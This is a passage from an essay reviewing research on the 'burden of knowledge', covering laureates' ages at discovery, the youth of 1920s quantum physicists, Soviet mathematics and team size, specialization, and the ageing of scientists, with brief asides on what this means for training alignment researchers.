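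Jones applied the formula to 294 laureates and great inventors born in the United States, where census records supplied the ages of the population. He assumed that productivity rises along an S-shaped curve as people finish training and start work, then falls along another in later life, and he let both curves shift over the century. The average age at which the laureates and inventors became active in research rose from about 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000, and the age of peak productivity rose from around 30 to nearly 40. The later-life decline hardly shifted, so they did not make up for the late start by staying productive for longer. Jones estimated that they lost about 30 per cent of their lifetime potential for innovation as a result.

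The later start would have raised the average age at discovery by about five years if the population's ages had stayed as they were in 1950. The ageing population would have raised it by about three years if careers had stayed as they were in 1950. The later start accounts for roughly 60 per cent of the change and the ageing population for 40 per cent. This split is approximate, because the standard error on the eight-year delay is about three years, so the true delay could be anywhere from roughly two to fourteen years.

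Jones inferred the start of the career from the ages at which people made discoveries, so the estimate alone doesn't show whether they spent the years before their careers began studying. To check, he looked at the age at which laureates received their highest degree, nearly always a doctorate. That age rose by about four years over the century, half of the estimated delay. Postdoctoral posts and learning on the job might account for some of the rest.

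The two world wars provided something closer to an experiment, because each broke out when some future laureates were between their first degree and their doctorate. Whether someone was at that stage in 1914 or 1939 depended mostly on when they were born, so these people should otherwise resemble other laureates. Each war delayed their doctorates by about two years. The 66 people whom the Second World War interrupted were also two to three years older when they did their prize-winning work. The First World War had little effect on the age at discovery, but it interrupted only ten people.

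These laureates evidently made up the training they had missed, and Jones took this as a sign that discovery requires training. This is reasonable evidence, but universities would have required a thesis after the war whether or not it helped anyone make discoveries, and war interrupted research as well as study.

Jones also considered two explanations that don't involve knowledge, but neither accounts for why the trend reversed for a time in physics. One is that research may have come to depend more on grants, so young scientists need longer to build the reputation to win them. But laureates in economics also became older, and they had little need of large grants. The other is that longer lives might make long study more worthwhile. But Americans who reached the age of 10 in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and few people make great discoveries after that.

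### The exception in physics

Quantum mechanics describes how matter and radiation behave at the scale of atoms. Historians usually date its creation from 1900, when Max Planck proposed that energy comes in discrete packets, to 1925–1927, when physicists gave it consistent foundations. During those years and shortly afterwards, young people did an unusually large share of the best work in physics.

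In the curves Jones and Weinberg fitted, the share of prize-winning physics done by age 30 peaked at 31 per cent in 1923, and the share done by age 40 peaked at 78 per cent in 1934. The peak years are uncertain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 1905 to 1942 for work done by age 30 and 1924 to 1944 for work done by age 40. Nothing similar happened in chemistry or medicine, so a cause common to all the sciences is unlikely.

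Werner Heisenberg developed matrix mechanics, the first complete version of quantum mechanics, in 1925, when he was 23. His colleagues did not consider him especially young, since Wolfgang Pauli did his Nobel Prize-winning work at 25 and Paul Dirac at 26. Dirac wrote a verse saying that a physicist is better dead than alive once he is past his thirtieth year.

At 21, Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination because he knew so little classical electromagnetism, the established theory of electricity, magnetism and light. For most of the previous half-century, such a gap would have been a bad sign in a physicist, but within four years he had produced both matrix mechanics and the uncertainty principle. Jones and Weinberg suggest that training in classical physics had come to matter less.

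One examination is weak evidence, so they looked for the same change in three broader measures. The first was the share of prize-winning achievements that they classified as having an important theoretical component. In physics, this share peaked at 46 per cent in 1933. Theoretical work is more abstract and deductive, and may depend less on knowledge that takes years to build up.

The second was the share of laureates who had their doctorate by age 25. Most laureates at the start of the century did, but by the end almost none in physics or chemistry did. In physics this share also rose before it fell. It peaked in 1911, earlier than the others, but the confidence interval for that year runs from 1886 to 1936.

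For the third measure, Jones and Weinberg took the 100 most cited papers of each year in each field and calculated the average age of the work those papers cited. They compared this with the average for the rest of science and engineering to remove the effect of general changes in citation habits. Leading physics papers' reliance on recent work peaked in 1935, with an interval of 1930 to 1940. In Kellogg School of Management's *Scientific productivity increases with age* (2011), Weinberg explained that older physicists may have had no advantage in this period because their "more complete knowledge of older work wasn't necessary".

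An influx of young physicists could produce the same pattern even if old work were as useful as ever, because newcomers might simply prefer to cite new papers. Jones and Weinberg therefore followed individual physicists through their careers. The same people came to cite recent work more, then less, with a peak around 1920. This is their best evidence that the knowledge physicists needed had changed, as well as the makeup of the field.

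### Theorists, doctorates and age

Across all three sciences, Jones and Weinberg estimated how a laureate's age at the prize-winning work was related to the kind of work and the age at the highest degree:

age at prize-winning work = 31.9 + 0.304 × (age at degree) − 4.4 (if theoretical)

A laureate with a doctorate at 25 would be expected to do prize-winning experimental work at 39.5, or theoretical work at 35.1. With a doctorate at 30, the ages would be 41.0 and 36.6. Each extra year before the doctorate is associated with a delay of about 0.3 years in the prize-winning work.

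Both relationships are statistically solid, but neither is large enough to account for much of the ageing. The age at which laureates finished their degrees rose by about four years over the century. Multiplying that by 0.3 accounts for only 1.2 years of the ageing. Even if physics had gone from no theoretical prizes to 46 per cent, the average age would have fallen by only two years. Jones and Weinberg found that the swing towards youth and back also appears among theorists and experimenters separately, so a change in the mix of the two does not fully explain it.

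The effect of training may be larger than 0.3, because the date of a degree is a poor measure of when someone finished learning, and such errors make a real relationship look weaker than it is. The Nobel-winning economists Maurice Allais, Ronald Coase and Richard Stone received their doctorates at 38, 41 and 44, after years of successful research.

The effect could also be smaller. A person who finishes a doctorate at 22 is probably a fast learner with an early start, and might have made discoveries young under any system. If so, giving everyone a doctorate a year sooner would not bring their discoveries forward by four months. Similarly, people who are brilliant at 23 may choose theory because they can succeed in it without running a laboratory, in which case moving an experimenter into theory would not make that person any quicker. Jones and Weinberg say they have not identified causes,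 and that the norms and institutions of science may have played a part.

The match between the curves in physics is also weakened by its reliance on a single episode. Theory, early doctorates, recent citations and youthful discovery all rose and fell once, at roughly the same time. Anything else that rose and fell in physics over those decades would match just as well.

### Old knowledge and new fields

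By the 1920s, physics had centuries of mechanics behind it, and students were still learning a large body of classical theory. According to Jones, existing theory could not explain a limited set of experimental puzzles, and young people could reach the frontier by mastering them. Experience with the old theory became less valuable. Kuhn described this kind of revolution, and early twentieth-century physics was his main example.

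Jones set out the logic in a simple model of a researcher who wants to contribute as much as possible over a lifetime. The researcher studies until age E and then works until age T, choosing E to maximize

f(E) × ∫ g(a) da, with the integral running from E to T

Here f(E) is how much training adds to the researcher's output, and g(a) is natural ability at age a. More study raises f(E) but leaves fewer years to use that ability. If training is worth very little until a person reaches the frontier, and getting there takes knowledge of A, B and C, everyone studies until they know all three. Once someone discovers D, the next generation has to learn D as well. A revolution that makes A and B unnecessary lets people start contributing sooner.

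In Jones's model, inventors respond to a simpler field by learning more of it, so they train for just as long. Physicists seem instead to have trained for less time and started contributing earlier, at least while the revolution lasted. After the late 1920s they went back to extending and refining an established theory, and their age at discovery began to rise again.

The older physics remained useful. Dirac built on Hamiltonian mechanics, a nineteenth-century reformulation of Newtonian mechanics, and Einstein's early work drew on Maxwell's electromagnetism. The young physicists also still needed training. Heisenberg had his doctorate before he did the work that made him famous, and among all the laureates and great inventors in Jones's data, only 7 per cent had made their great contribution by the age of 26. The revolution made early success more common among people who already had a serious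 education in physics and mathematics.

A field can be new without offering this advantage. Neutrino astronomy is young, but nobody gets far in it without learning particle physics, a much older field. For alignment, the field's age therefore matters less than how much machine-learning expertise a newcomer can do without. If AI systems took over most of the programming, for example, some of that expertise would lose its value. That would resemble the physics of the 1920s more closely than the shortage of older alignment papers does.

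Citations would be a misleading test for such a change in alignment. Alignment papers would cite mostly recent work even if older knowledge were essential, because the field has few old papers and researchers rarely cite the textbooks they learned linear algebra from. Following individuals, as Jones and Weinberg did, would be more informative. A study could compare machine-learning researchers who had published for years before moving into alignment with people who entered without that experience, and check whether the experience still gives an advantage.

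## Mathematicians after the fall of the Soviet Union: specialization and teamwork

In 1955 the average paper in science or engineering had 1.9 authors, and by 2000 it had 3.5. Teams grew in all but one of 171 subfields. Over the same period, the share of social science papers with more than one author rose from 17.5 to 51.5 per cent. The arts and humanities were the only fields where people still wrote more than nine papers in ten alone.

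Inventors' teams grew too, and in Jones's model they grow because people with narrower expertise need more colleagues. But teams may also have grown for other reasons. Cheaper travel and email make it easier to work with someone far away. Physicists have to share expensive equipment, such as particle accelerators. Laboratories now list as authors people they would once have thanked in a footnote. Academics who need a steady supply of publications can spread their risk by joining several projects.

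Mathematicians need almost no equipment, yet the share of their papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 per cent, and the average number of authors from 1.22 to 1.84. Equipment therefore can't be the whole explanation for the growth of teams. The other causes are harder to separate because they all changed gradually over the same decades, as did the amount there was to know. Mathematics around 1990 helps with this problem, because knowledge suddenly increased in some parts of the field but not in others.

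### The arrival of Soviet mathematics

For most of the twentieth century, Soviet mathematicians worked largely in isolation from the West. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, describe how a political campaign in 1936 accused the Moscow mathematician Nikolai Luzin of saving his best results for foreign journals. From then on, his colleagues published almost exclusively in Russian and in Soviet journals. The authorities opened letters from abroad, and mathematicians needed permission to travel or publish outside the country.

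Soviet and American mathematicians developed different strengths, partly by chance. Andrey Kolmogorov attracted some of the best young Soviet mathematicians to probability and related subjects, but Soviet algebraic geometry had no comparable figure and remained weak. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American paper in integral equations, but only 0.06 in statistics.

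The isolation ended around 1990, which few people on either side had expected. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck for 20 years on a problem about how ordered sets become disordered, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then Nicolai Reshetikhin, a Soviet visitor, told him that Soviet scientists had already done a lot of work on such problems.

Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, treated these events as a natural experiment, an outside event that affected some researchers more than others, much as an experimenter might have arranged. If having more to learn leads to larger teams, after 1990, teams outside the Soviet Union should have grown fastest in the subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest.

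The study covers papers published in theoretical mathematics between 1970 and 2010 and ranks 33 subfields by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s. It mainly compares the three highest-ranked subfields (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the three lowest-ranked (geometry, manifolds and commutative rings). It excludes every paper with a Soviet author, because new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians would have enlarged teams even if nobody had more to learn. About 133,000 papers remained.

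| Subfields | Average authors before 1990 | Average authors after 1990 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-rich | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Soviet-poor | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

If teams in the Soviet-rich subfields had grown by only 23 per cent, they would have reached about 1.65 authors. The actual figure is 8 per cent higher, or about one extra author for every eight papers. Comparing the two growth rates removes permanent differences between the groups and the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as email. It does not remove the effect of other changes after 1990 that influenced one group more than the other.

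The three Soviet-rich subfields in the main comparison are all branches of analysis, the part of mathematics that grew out of calculus, while the other three belong to geometry and algebra. Anything else that encouraged collaboration in analysis after 1990 would therefore look like an effect of Soviet knowledge. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the top three subfields with all 30 others, the additional growth fell to 5 per cent, and when they counted the top five or ten as Soviet-rich, it was 4 per cent. When they used the full ranking instead of two groups, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Subfields with less Soviet work should show a weaker effect, but the result still depends heavily on a few subfields. With only six subfields in the main comparison, standard methods also tend to understate the margin of error.

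### Timing, citations and specialization

Agrawal and colleagues found that the gap in team size between Soviet-rich and other subfields was stable from 1971 to 1990 and then began to widen, so the change did not predate the Soviet collapse. The widening became statistically significant after about eight years and continued until 2010. A slow response is plausible if newcomers adapt more than established mathematicians do, since a field takes years to fill with newcomers. But the delay also left time for other causes to have an effect.

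To check that mathematicians elsewhere had used the Soviet work, they counted references in 1,012 papers published in leading journals between 1988 and 1993. After 1990, references to Soviet journals rose by about 0.4 more per paper in Soviet-rich subfields than in Soviet-poor ones. This is a large change, because the average paper in the sample had only 0.3 such references. Most of the increase came from papers with larger teams.

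Borjas and Doran found the same thing on a larger scale. The share of American mathematicians' citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled. Citations to Soviet papers written before 1990 also rose, to about 40 per cent above their earlier trend, so Americans were catching up on old work as well as new. Many Soviet journals had been available in English translation for decades, but Americans seem to have read them less than one would expect.

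Agrawal and colleagues then measured specialization by counting the narrow subject codes under which each mathematician had published in the previous five years. After 1990, this count fell by 7 per cent more in the Soviet-rich subfields than in the Soviet-poor ones. Among mathematicians who had published their first paper exactly five years earlier, it fell by 6 per cent more. When the researchers followed the same individuals over time, the difference was only 1 per cent. Most of the narrowing therefore seems to have come from new people entering the field, while established mathematicians changed little. This fits the burden-of-knowledge explanation, because newcomers can still choose how broadly to train.

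However, the measure does not adjust for the number of papers a mathematician writes, and one who writes fewer papers has fewer chances to publish under different codes. If mathematicians in the Soviet-rich subfields began to publish less, they would look more specialized even if they knew as much as before.

### Competition for jobs and journals

American mathematicians whose work resembled Soviet mathematics began to publish less after the Soviet Union collapsed. About 1,050 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, compared with 6.8 for Americans who had been active before 1990. Unemployment among new American mathematics doctorates reached 12 per cent in 1991, which the American Mathematical Society attributed partly to highly qualified immigrants.

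Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American mathematician's earlier publications matched the Soviet mix of subjects. They estimated that after 1992 a mathematician with complete overlap published 0.13 fewer papers a year than one whose work was unrelated. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, or about a third of the average American's output. Few people overlapped completely (the highest correlation among the ten most prolific Americans was about 0.6), so the typical loss was smaller. Mathematicians with more overlap also became less likely to write an outstanding paper, and the weaker ones more often moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly replaced the lost American ones, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that mathematics as a whole had grown much.

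This kind of competition could make teams larger by itself. Two mathematicians who would each have written one paper alone can instead write two together, so each can list two publications when applying for a job. Teams in the Soviet-rich subfields would then grow after 1990 even if no one had more to learn.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore looked at Japan, which ranks highly in mathematics but had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians. In Japanese journals, teams in the Soviet-rich subfields grew by an extra 7 per cent. The figure was 10 per cent in those without an international ranking, where foreign authors were presumably less common. *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2016), the published version of the study, also reported that the effect in countries outside the United States was unrelated to how many Soviet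 scholars lived there.

This is good evidence that competition for jobs was not the main cause. It is weaker evidence against competition for space in journals, because mathematicians in Tokyo and Moscow can submit to the same journal without moving. Borjas and Doran found that a country's loss of output depended both on how many émigrés it received and on how closely it was connected to the world market for publications. The unranked Japanese journals are probably the least exposed to that market, so they provide the most persuasive evidence. New knowledge probably made teams larger, but competition may account for some of the 8 per cent, and for more of the apparent specialization.

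### How much the Soviet case explains

Even if new knowledge accounted for the whole 8 per cent, that is only about a quarter of the 33 per cent growth in team size in the Soviet-rich subfields. The share due to new knowledge could be higher, because ordinary progress in mathematics may also have enlarged teams in both groups of subfields. Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless declined to call a quarter the minimum, because the estimate depends on several other assumptions. It may also be too high for fields such as physics, where shared equipment accounts for more of the growth.

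A sudden increase in knowledge may also have different effects from a gradual one. Mathematicians in 1990 faced decades of unfamiliar work all at once. When knowledge accumulates slowly, textbook authors have time to simplify it and teachers have time to drop what students no longer need, so researchers may need less help from colleagues to absorb it.

Agrawal and colleagues did not measure how long mathematicians trained. Their data cover papers, authors and subjects, but not years of study or age at first publication. The study supports two of the changes Jones looked for, larger teams and narrower expertise, but does not show whether newcomers also studied for longer. In Jones's model they would not have needed to, because people respond to a deeper field by covering less of it. Even evidence that newcomers started their careers later would have been hard to interpret, because unemployed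 graduates may stay at university while they wait for a job.

### Specialists, generalists and the pace of change

The Soviet collapse also provides evidence about which researchers do best when a field speeds up. *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier* (Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili, 2019) compared specialists with generalists, whose experience is spread over several areas.

Generalists can bring an idea from one area into another. Specialists know their own area well enough to see where a new result fits, but they can get stuck in familiar methods. In an experiment that Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people solved five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all by the same method, and then got puzzles that had a much simpler solution. Without a warning to be careful, nobody found the simpler solution, but more than 60 per cent of those who were warned did.

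Teodoridis and colleagues argued that a field's pace determines which of these strengths matters more. In a slow field, specialists gradually use up the promising combinations of existing ideas, so outside ideas become more valuable. In a fast field, new results keep arriving, and people who divide their attention among several areas fall behind. The mathematicians' records matched this prediction, with generalists performing best where change was slower and specialists gaining the advantage where the Soviet work had sped it up. Specialists also became more sought after as collaborators in the faster areas, and generalists in the slower ones.

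The faster-moving areas also had the most competition from émigrés, so generalists may have fallen behind there partly because jobs and collaborators were scarce. The specialists who did well already knew their subject deeply when the Soviet work arrived. The study therefore suggests that deep knowledge helps in a fast-moving field, but a short, narrow training may not provide it.

Researchers in a fast field also have to spend more time keeping up with each other. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) models this for a community of N researchers. Each researcher's knowledge is a whole number, and each acts at random moments, on average once per unit of time. In one version, everybody knows who is ahead. When researchers at the front act, they make a discovery, which raises their knowledge by one. When researchers who are behind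 act, they copy the leader.

Just after a discovery, only one person is at the front, so the chance that the next action is another discovery is 1/N. If someone else acts instead, that person catches up. Two people are then at the front, and the chance rises to 2/N, and so on. The probability that the first n actions all go to catching up is

r(n) = (1 − 1/N)(1 − 2/N) … (1 − n/N) ≈ exp(−n²/2N)

Adding these probabilities for every n from zero upwards gives the average number of actions per discovery, which is about √(πN/2). The community performs N actions per unit of time, so it makes discoveries at a rate of

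speed ≈ √(2N/π)

A community of 100 people makes about 8 discoveries per unit of time, and a community of 400 makes about 16. Four times as many people make only twice as many discoveries because they spend more of their time learning from each other. Discoveries account for about 8 per cent of actions in the smaller community and 4 per cent in the larger one.

In another version, nobody knows who is ahead, and everyone divides their time between discovery and learning in the same fixed proportion. The model's formulas imply that two researchers progress fastest if they spend about 95 per cent of their time on discovery. In a very large community, the best share is about 72 per cent.

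The model is purely theoretical, and it leaves out the main feature of the burden of knowledge. In the model, a researcher catches up with the leader in a single action, however far behind they are, so catching up never gets harder as knowledge accumulates. The model also treats knowledge as a single line, so nobody can reduce the load by specializing. It does describe the effort of staying up to date, which depends on how many people are active in a field and how fast they work. A young field such as alignment could therefore require a lot of reading once many people work in it, even if there is little older work to learn.

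### Recent evidence on breadth

Teams have continued to grow, but individual researchers have not clearly become narrower. *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) sampled 47,959 articles published in six fields between 2010 and 2025. Teams grew by 37 per cent between 2010 and 2022, and the topics of individual papers became slightly narrower, but the work those papers cited stayed about as varied or became slightly more so.

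Nee and colleagues also reconstructed the earlier publications of about 1,300 established researchers. Between 2010–2014 and 2019–2022, the breadth of their recent work rose by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the range of uncertainty includes a fall of less than 0.01. This is some evidence against the burden of knowledge as an explanation of recent team growth, because researchers should then have become more specialized. But the sample included only researchers with at least three earlier publications, and the Soviet case suggests that narrowing happens mainly among newcomers. The study also found no systematic break from earlier trends after 2022, when AI tools that can search literature and write code became widely available.

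Data over a longer period show more sign of narrowing. In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied 2.3 million scientists, counting them as specialists if at least half of their first-authored papers were in one of 292 fields. The share of generalists fell from about 55 per cent in the 1960s to 40 per cent in the 2010s.

Specialization is generally associated with more citations. In Nee and colleagues' sample, researchers with one standard deviation more experience in a paper's subfield scored about 8 per cent higher on a measure of citations, while breadth made no detectable difference. In biomedicine, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compared the same researchers at different times and found that one standard deviation more specialization was associated with 25.7 per cent more citations per paper. The benefit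 was smaller for more experienced researchers.

A similar pattern appears in how often scientists change topic. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng et al., 2019) found that the most productive scientists switched less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more than average later. This doesn't show that switching early is harmful, because people may leave a topic when their work on it is going badly.

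Citations and productivity may also be the wrong measures for the most original work. Risha and colleagues looked for disruptive papers, meaning those that later authors cite without also citing the older work behind them. Among teams that combined several fields, those made up of generalists had 31 per cent higher odds of writing a highly disruptive paper than those made up of specialists. The researchers excluded teams with both generalists and specialists, which are common in practice. Most of the scientists with enough papers to track stayed specialists or generalists throughout their careers, so the difference may reflect the kind of people who become generalists, and training more people broadly would not necessarily have the same effect.

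*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews data on 34,839 top adult performers in science, sport, music and chess. One of the studies it covers compared 45 German Nobel laureates with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award. The laureates had more experience in other disciplines and in work outside science. They were less likely to have won a scholarship as students, and they took longer to become full professors. Across the science studies, the difference in experience outside a researcher's own discipline was moderately large, at 0.58 standard deviations.

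These comparisons are between the very best and the nearly best, so they can mislead about everyone else. Suppose a scientist can win a national award through either a brilliant start or an exceptional discovery later. Winners who started slowly must then have made an exceptional discovery, so slow starters will do better among the winners even if a fast start is an advantage for scientists in general. Selection of this kind could cause early success to be associated with lower peak achievement. Güllich and colleagues argued that two other statistical explanations, a limited range of ability and the tendency of extreme scores to become less extreme, would not. They also accept that early high achievers are more likely than other people to reach the top.

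### The pivot penalty

Researchers who gain breadth by moving to another field are usually less successful afterwards. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier work by Hill and colleagues, who found that researchers who moved to a different research community had less success publishing and received fewer citations. The further they moved from their previous work, the less impact the new work had. Hill and colleagues found support for the idea that this "pivot penalty" arises because researchers' expertise, reputation and contacts remain tied to their old community.

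A referee's report on an earlier version, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but argued that the study had neglected the benefits of changing direction. The referee also suggested that the rewards might come at a different time, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields. The study is also difficult to apply to the burden of knowledge, because a newcomer without a reputation or contacts may receive few citations even after learning everything the new field requires.

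Students applying for a doctorate have less reputation to lose than researchers who change fields later, so they offer a cleaner test. Xiang and colleagues studied 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 per cent, the applicant wanted to enter a different field from their previous degree. After adjusting for grades and other characteristics, the researchers found that an average-sized change of field reduced the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 per cent. A recommendation from someone in the new field may remove most of this disadvantage, though the evidence is less certain.

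Among students who enrolled, those who had made an average-sized change were 10.7 per cent less likely to graduate at any given time, though the plausible range is wide, from about 1 to 19 per cent. They published about as many papers and received about as many citations as other students, and were no more likely to be among the most productive or most cited. This would be expected if they had more to learn at first and then caught up, but course requirements could also have delayed their degrees without delaying their research.

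## The ageing of the scientific workforce: knowledge or institutions

Course requirements are only one way institutions can delay researchers who already know enough to contribute. Universities can lengthen the doctorate, keep graduates in temporary posts and let senior professors stay in their jobs longer. Funders can prefer applicants with a track record. If practices like these explain why scientists start late, their starting age is weak evidence of how much they had to learn.

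The American scientific workforce has aged. Fons-Rosen, Gaulé and Hrendash (2023), in *Why Has Science Become an Old Man's Game?*, report that between 1960 and 2010 the median age rose from 41 to 51 among chemistry professors and from 35 to 44 among authors of mathematics articles. The median age of the whole American labour force was slightly above 40 in both years, so general ageing doesn't explain the rise.

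### Waiting to become independent

After the doctorate, many scientists take one or more postdoctoral posts, which are temporary research jobs in a senior scientist's group. Like longer doctorates, these posts give professors inexpensive skilled labour. They also give universities a longer record for judging applicants.

Competition for academic posts can make researchers wait longer for one. In the 1960s about one in five graduate students became a professor at a research-intensive American university, but by 2015 only about one in twenty did. When a post attracts many qualified people, each has a reason to spend another year publishing because their rivals will. The average age of new chemistry professors rose from 32 to 36 between 1965 and 2005. Competition could explain the whole increase, but so could four more years of necessary study, since a CV doesn't show whether someone took a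 second postdoctoral post to learn more or to compete for a job.

The delay is even longer for first grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main public funder of medical research in the United States. According to *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008), people with PhDs won their first NIH grant at an average age of 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004. The latest official figures, in NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026), cover the R01, the agency's standard grant for an independent project, and similar grants.

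| Fiscal year | First-time recipients | Average age | Median age | Median age, PhDs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,477 | 43.4 | 42 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2,526 | 43.4 | 42 | 41 |
| 2023 | 2,465 | 43.6 | 42 | 41 |
| 2024 | 2,254 | 43.9 | 43 | 41 |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 43.1 | 42 | 41 |

The average age for PhDs was 42.1 in 2025. If the older figures are comparable, it rose by more than seven years between 1970 and 2004 and by less than half a year over the next two decades. Clancy notes in *Age and the impact of innovations* that the age was still rising up to 2020, but the rise must have been slow.

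Medical knowledge has kept growing during this plateau, which suggests that the age at first grant is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. But NIH policies could be holding the age steady while the burden of knowledge rises. NIH gives priority to "early-stage investigators", who are within ten years of their final degree or clinical training and have not yet won a major grant, and its reviewers consider their applications separately.

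The small fall in 2025 also does not show that training got faster, since the median age at a first R01 was 43 in all five years. NIH made fewer awards in 2025, partly because it paid for more projects in full upfront. About 17 per cent of that year's newcomers won an R35, a grant that tends to go to younger people, compared with 10 per cent in 2021.

Early-stage applicants to NIH were almost as likely as established investigators to win a grant in 2025 (18.9 per cent against 19.6), according to *NIH Support for Early Stage Investigators in FYs 2024 and 2025* (NIH, 2026). They were less likely to reach the discussion stage of review (62 per cent against 69), but those who did were slightly more likely to be funded. Newcomers more than ten years past their degree had a success rate of only 10 per cent. They still made up two-fifths of the new winners, and their median age was 47, so they raise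 the average age of new winners considerably.

The bias may have been stronger in the past. Kwon's *Age-Related Bias in NIH Awards* describes research showing that the number of grant holders under 46 fell between 1982 and 2014, although NIH's later efforts to help newcomers were working. Success rates also leave out researchers who delayed applying because they expected reviewers to want more preliminary results. That delay would raise the age at first grant even if reviewers treated every application fairly.

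### Hiring, retirement and age at entry

Senior scientists also stay in their posts for longer than they once did. In the 1970s nearly all American universities forced professors to retire at a set age. Congress banned age discrimination at work in 1967 but at first exempted universities. From 1982 universities could not force professors to retire before 70, and in 1986 Congress passed amendments that abolished compulsory retirement for professors from January 1994.

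The end of mandatory retirement changed when professors retire less than one might expect, though it can delay younger researchers' careers because professors who stay on leave fewer vacancies. Among professors employed at 65, only about half were still employed at 69, both before and after the change in the law, but the burst of retirements at 70 and 71 disappeared.

Fons-Rosen and colleagues measured how much each of these causes contributed to the ageing of American chemistry departments. They used an American Chemical Society directory for prospective graduate students, which lists professors with their years of birth. They linked six editions from 1961 to 2011 to see when professors entered, how old they were, and when they left.

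They then built a simulation that moves forward ten years at a time. They started with 3,250 chemists in 1955 and removed 1,245, using the real departure rates for each age. Because universities at the time were hiring three people for every one who left, they then added 3,735 newcomers, with ages that matched those of real recruits. This gave 5,740 chemists for the next step. When they used the true figures for every decade, the simulated average age closely followed the real one, which rose from 38.9 in 1965 to 52.8 in 2005. The simulated average stayed at about 39 when they kept hiring, retirement and entry age at their 1960s values.

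To separate the causes, they let one or two of the three change as they really had and froze the rest.

| What changes after the 1960s | Share of the ageing reproduced | In years |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring only | 54.8% | 7.6 |
| Age at entry only | 26.4% | 3.7 |
| Retirement only | 6.4% | 0.9 |
| Hiring and retirement | 81.8% | 11.4 |
| Hiring and age at entry | 79.8% | 11.1 |
| Retirement and age at entry | 30.1% | 4.2 |

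Hiring matters most because of the boom in the 1960s, when federal research money was plentiful and the baby-boom generation was reaching college. Universities hired many young chemists then, but slowed to 1.4 hires per departure in the 1970s and fewer than one in the 1980s, while those hired during the boom grew older in their posts. Later retirement had little effect by itself, but in combination with hiring it added another 20 per cent, because the law changed just as the chemists hired in the 1960s were reaching retirement age.

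Later entry into the workforce explains 26 per cent of the ageing if it is the first factor added and about 18 per cent if it is the last. The burden of knowledge could directly explain at most that share, and some of it may be due to researchers waiting for jobs.

These results are strong evidence against using the average age of scientists to measure how much they have to learn, but weaker evidence that universities did something wrong. To keep the average age at 39, universities would have had to spend forty years hiring three chemists for every one who left, and by a rough calculation the profession would have grown tenfold. Some ageing was inevitable once that growth stopped. The economists Blau and Weinberg found that the average age of American scientists as a whole, which was 48.6 in 2008, would rise by another 2.3 years even if retirement rates and the other causes of ageing stayed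 the same.

The simulation also can't explain why chemists were four years older when they entered, because it takes the age of recruits as given. In the directory, a longer wait for a position would look the same as a longer education.

Fons-Rosen and colleagues found that each generation of chemists started later but published more papers than the previous one had at the same age, even when credit was divided among co-authors and the general rise in publishing was taken into account. This fits with universities choosing from a larger pool of able people, or with the extra years of training making researchers more productive. It fits less well with a burden of knowledge so heavy that each generation achieves less, though paper counts don't measure how much each paper contributed.

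### Replaced theories, better tools and institutional decay

The essay that disputes the burden of knowledge takes the institutional case further. It gives two arguments that the burden needn't grow and a third about why careers have changed anyway.

First, new theories often replace old ones. For centuries, astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards by adding extra circles, called epicycles, to the orbits. Mastering this system took years. After Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, later astronomers could improve on his model without learning the old epicycles. If researchers can often skip old theories in this way, knowledge does not pile up as the burden-of-knowledge theory requires.

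Astronomy is a favourable example because the old system was wrong. Newtonian physics works well for objects of ordinary size and speed, and physics students still learn it before relativity. Copernicus had to know the old astronomy well to show that his own was better, though the next generation could skip it. Heisenberg managed with gaps in his classical physics, but he did have training. Replacing old theories can reduce the burden for a time. But it could rule out the burden as the cause of a century of later starts only if it happened about as fast as knowledge accumulates. The ages of physicists after the 1920s suggest that it does not.

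The second argument is that tools let people use knowledge they haven't learned. A software entrepreneur can buy a laptop without understanding chip design, and a biologist can use an electron microscope she could never build, because specialists have put their knowledge into these products. On this view, people do specialize as knowledge grows, but specialization speeds up research.

This is true of a great deal of research, and it shows a weakness in using team size to measure specialization, since the people who built the microscope aren't listed as authors. But researchers can avoid learning how a tool works only as long as they can trust its results. A biologist who wants to know whether a strange image shows a new structure or a fault in the sample has to learn something about the microscope. This matters a good deal for alignment, where the neural network is often the thing under study.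 An interpretability researcher can leave the chips to someone else but has to understand the network.

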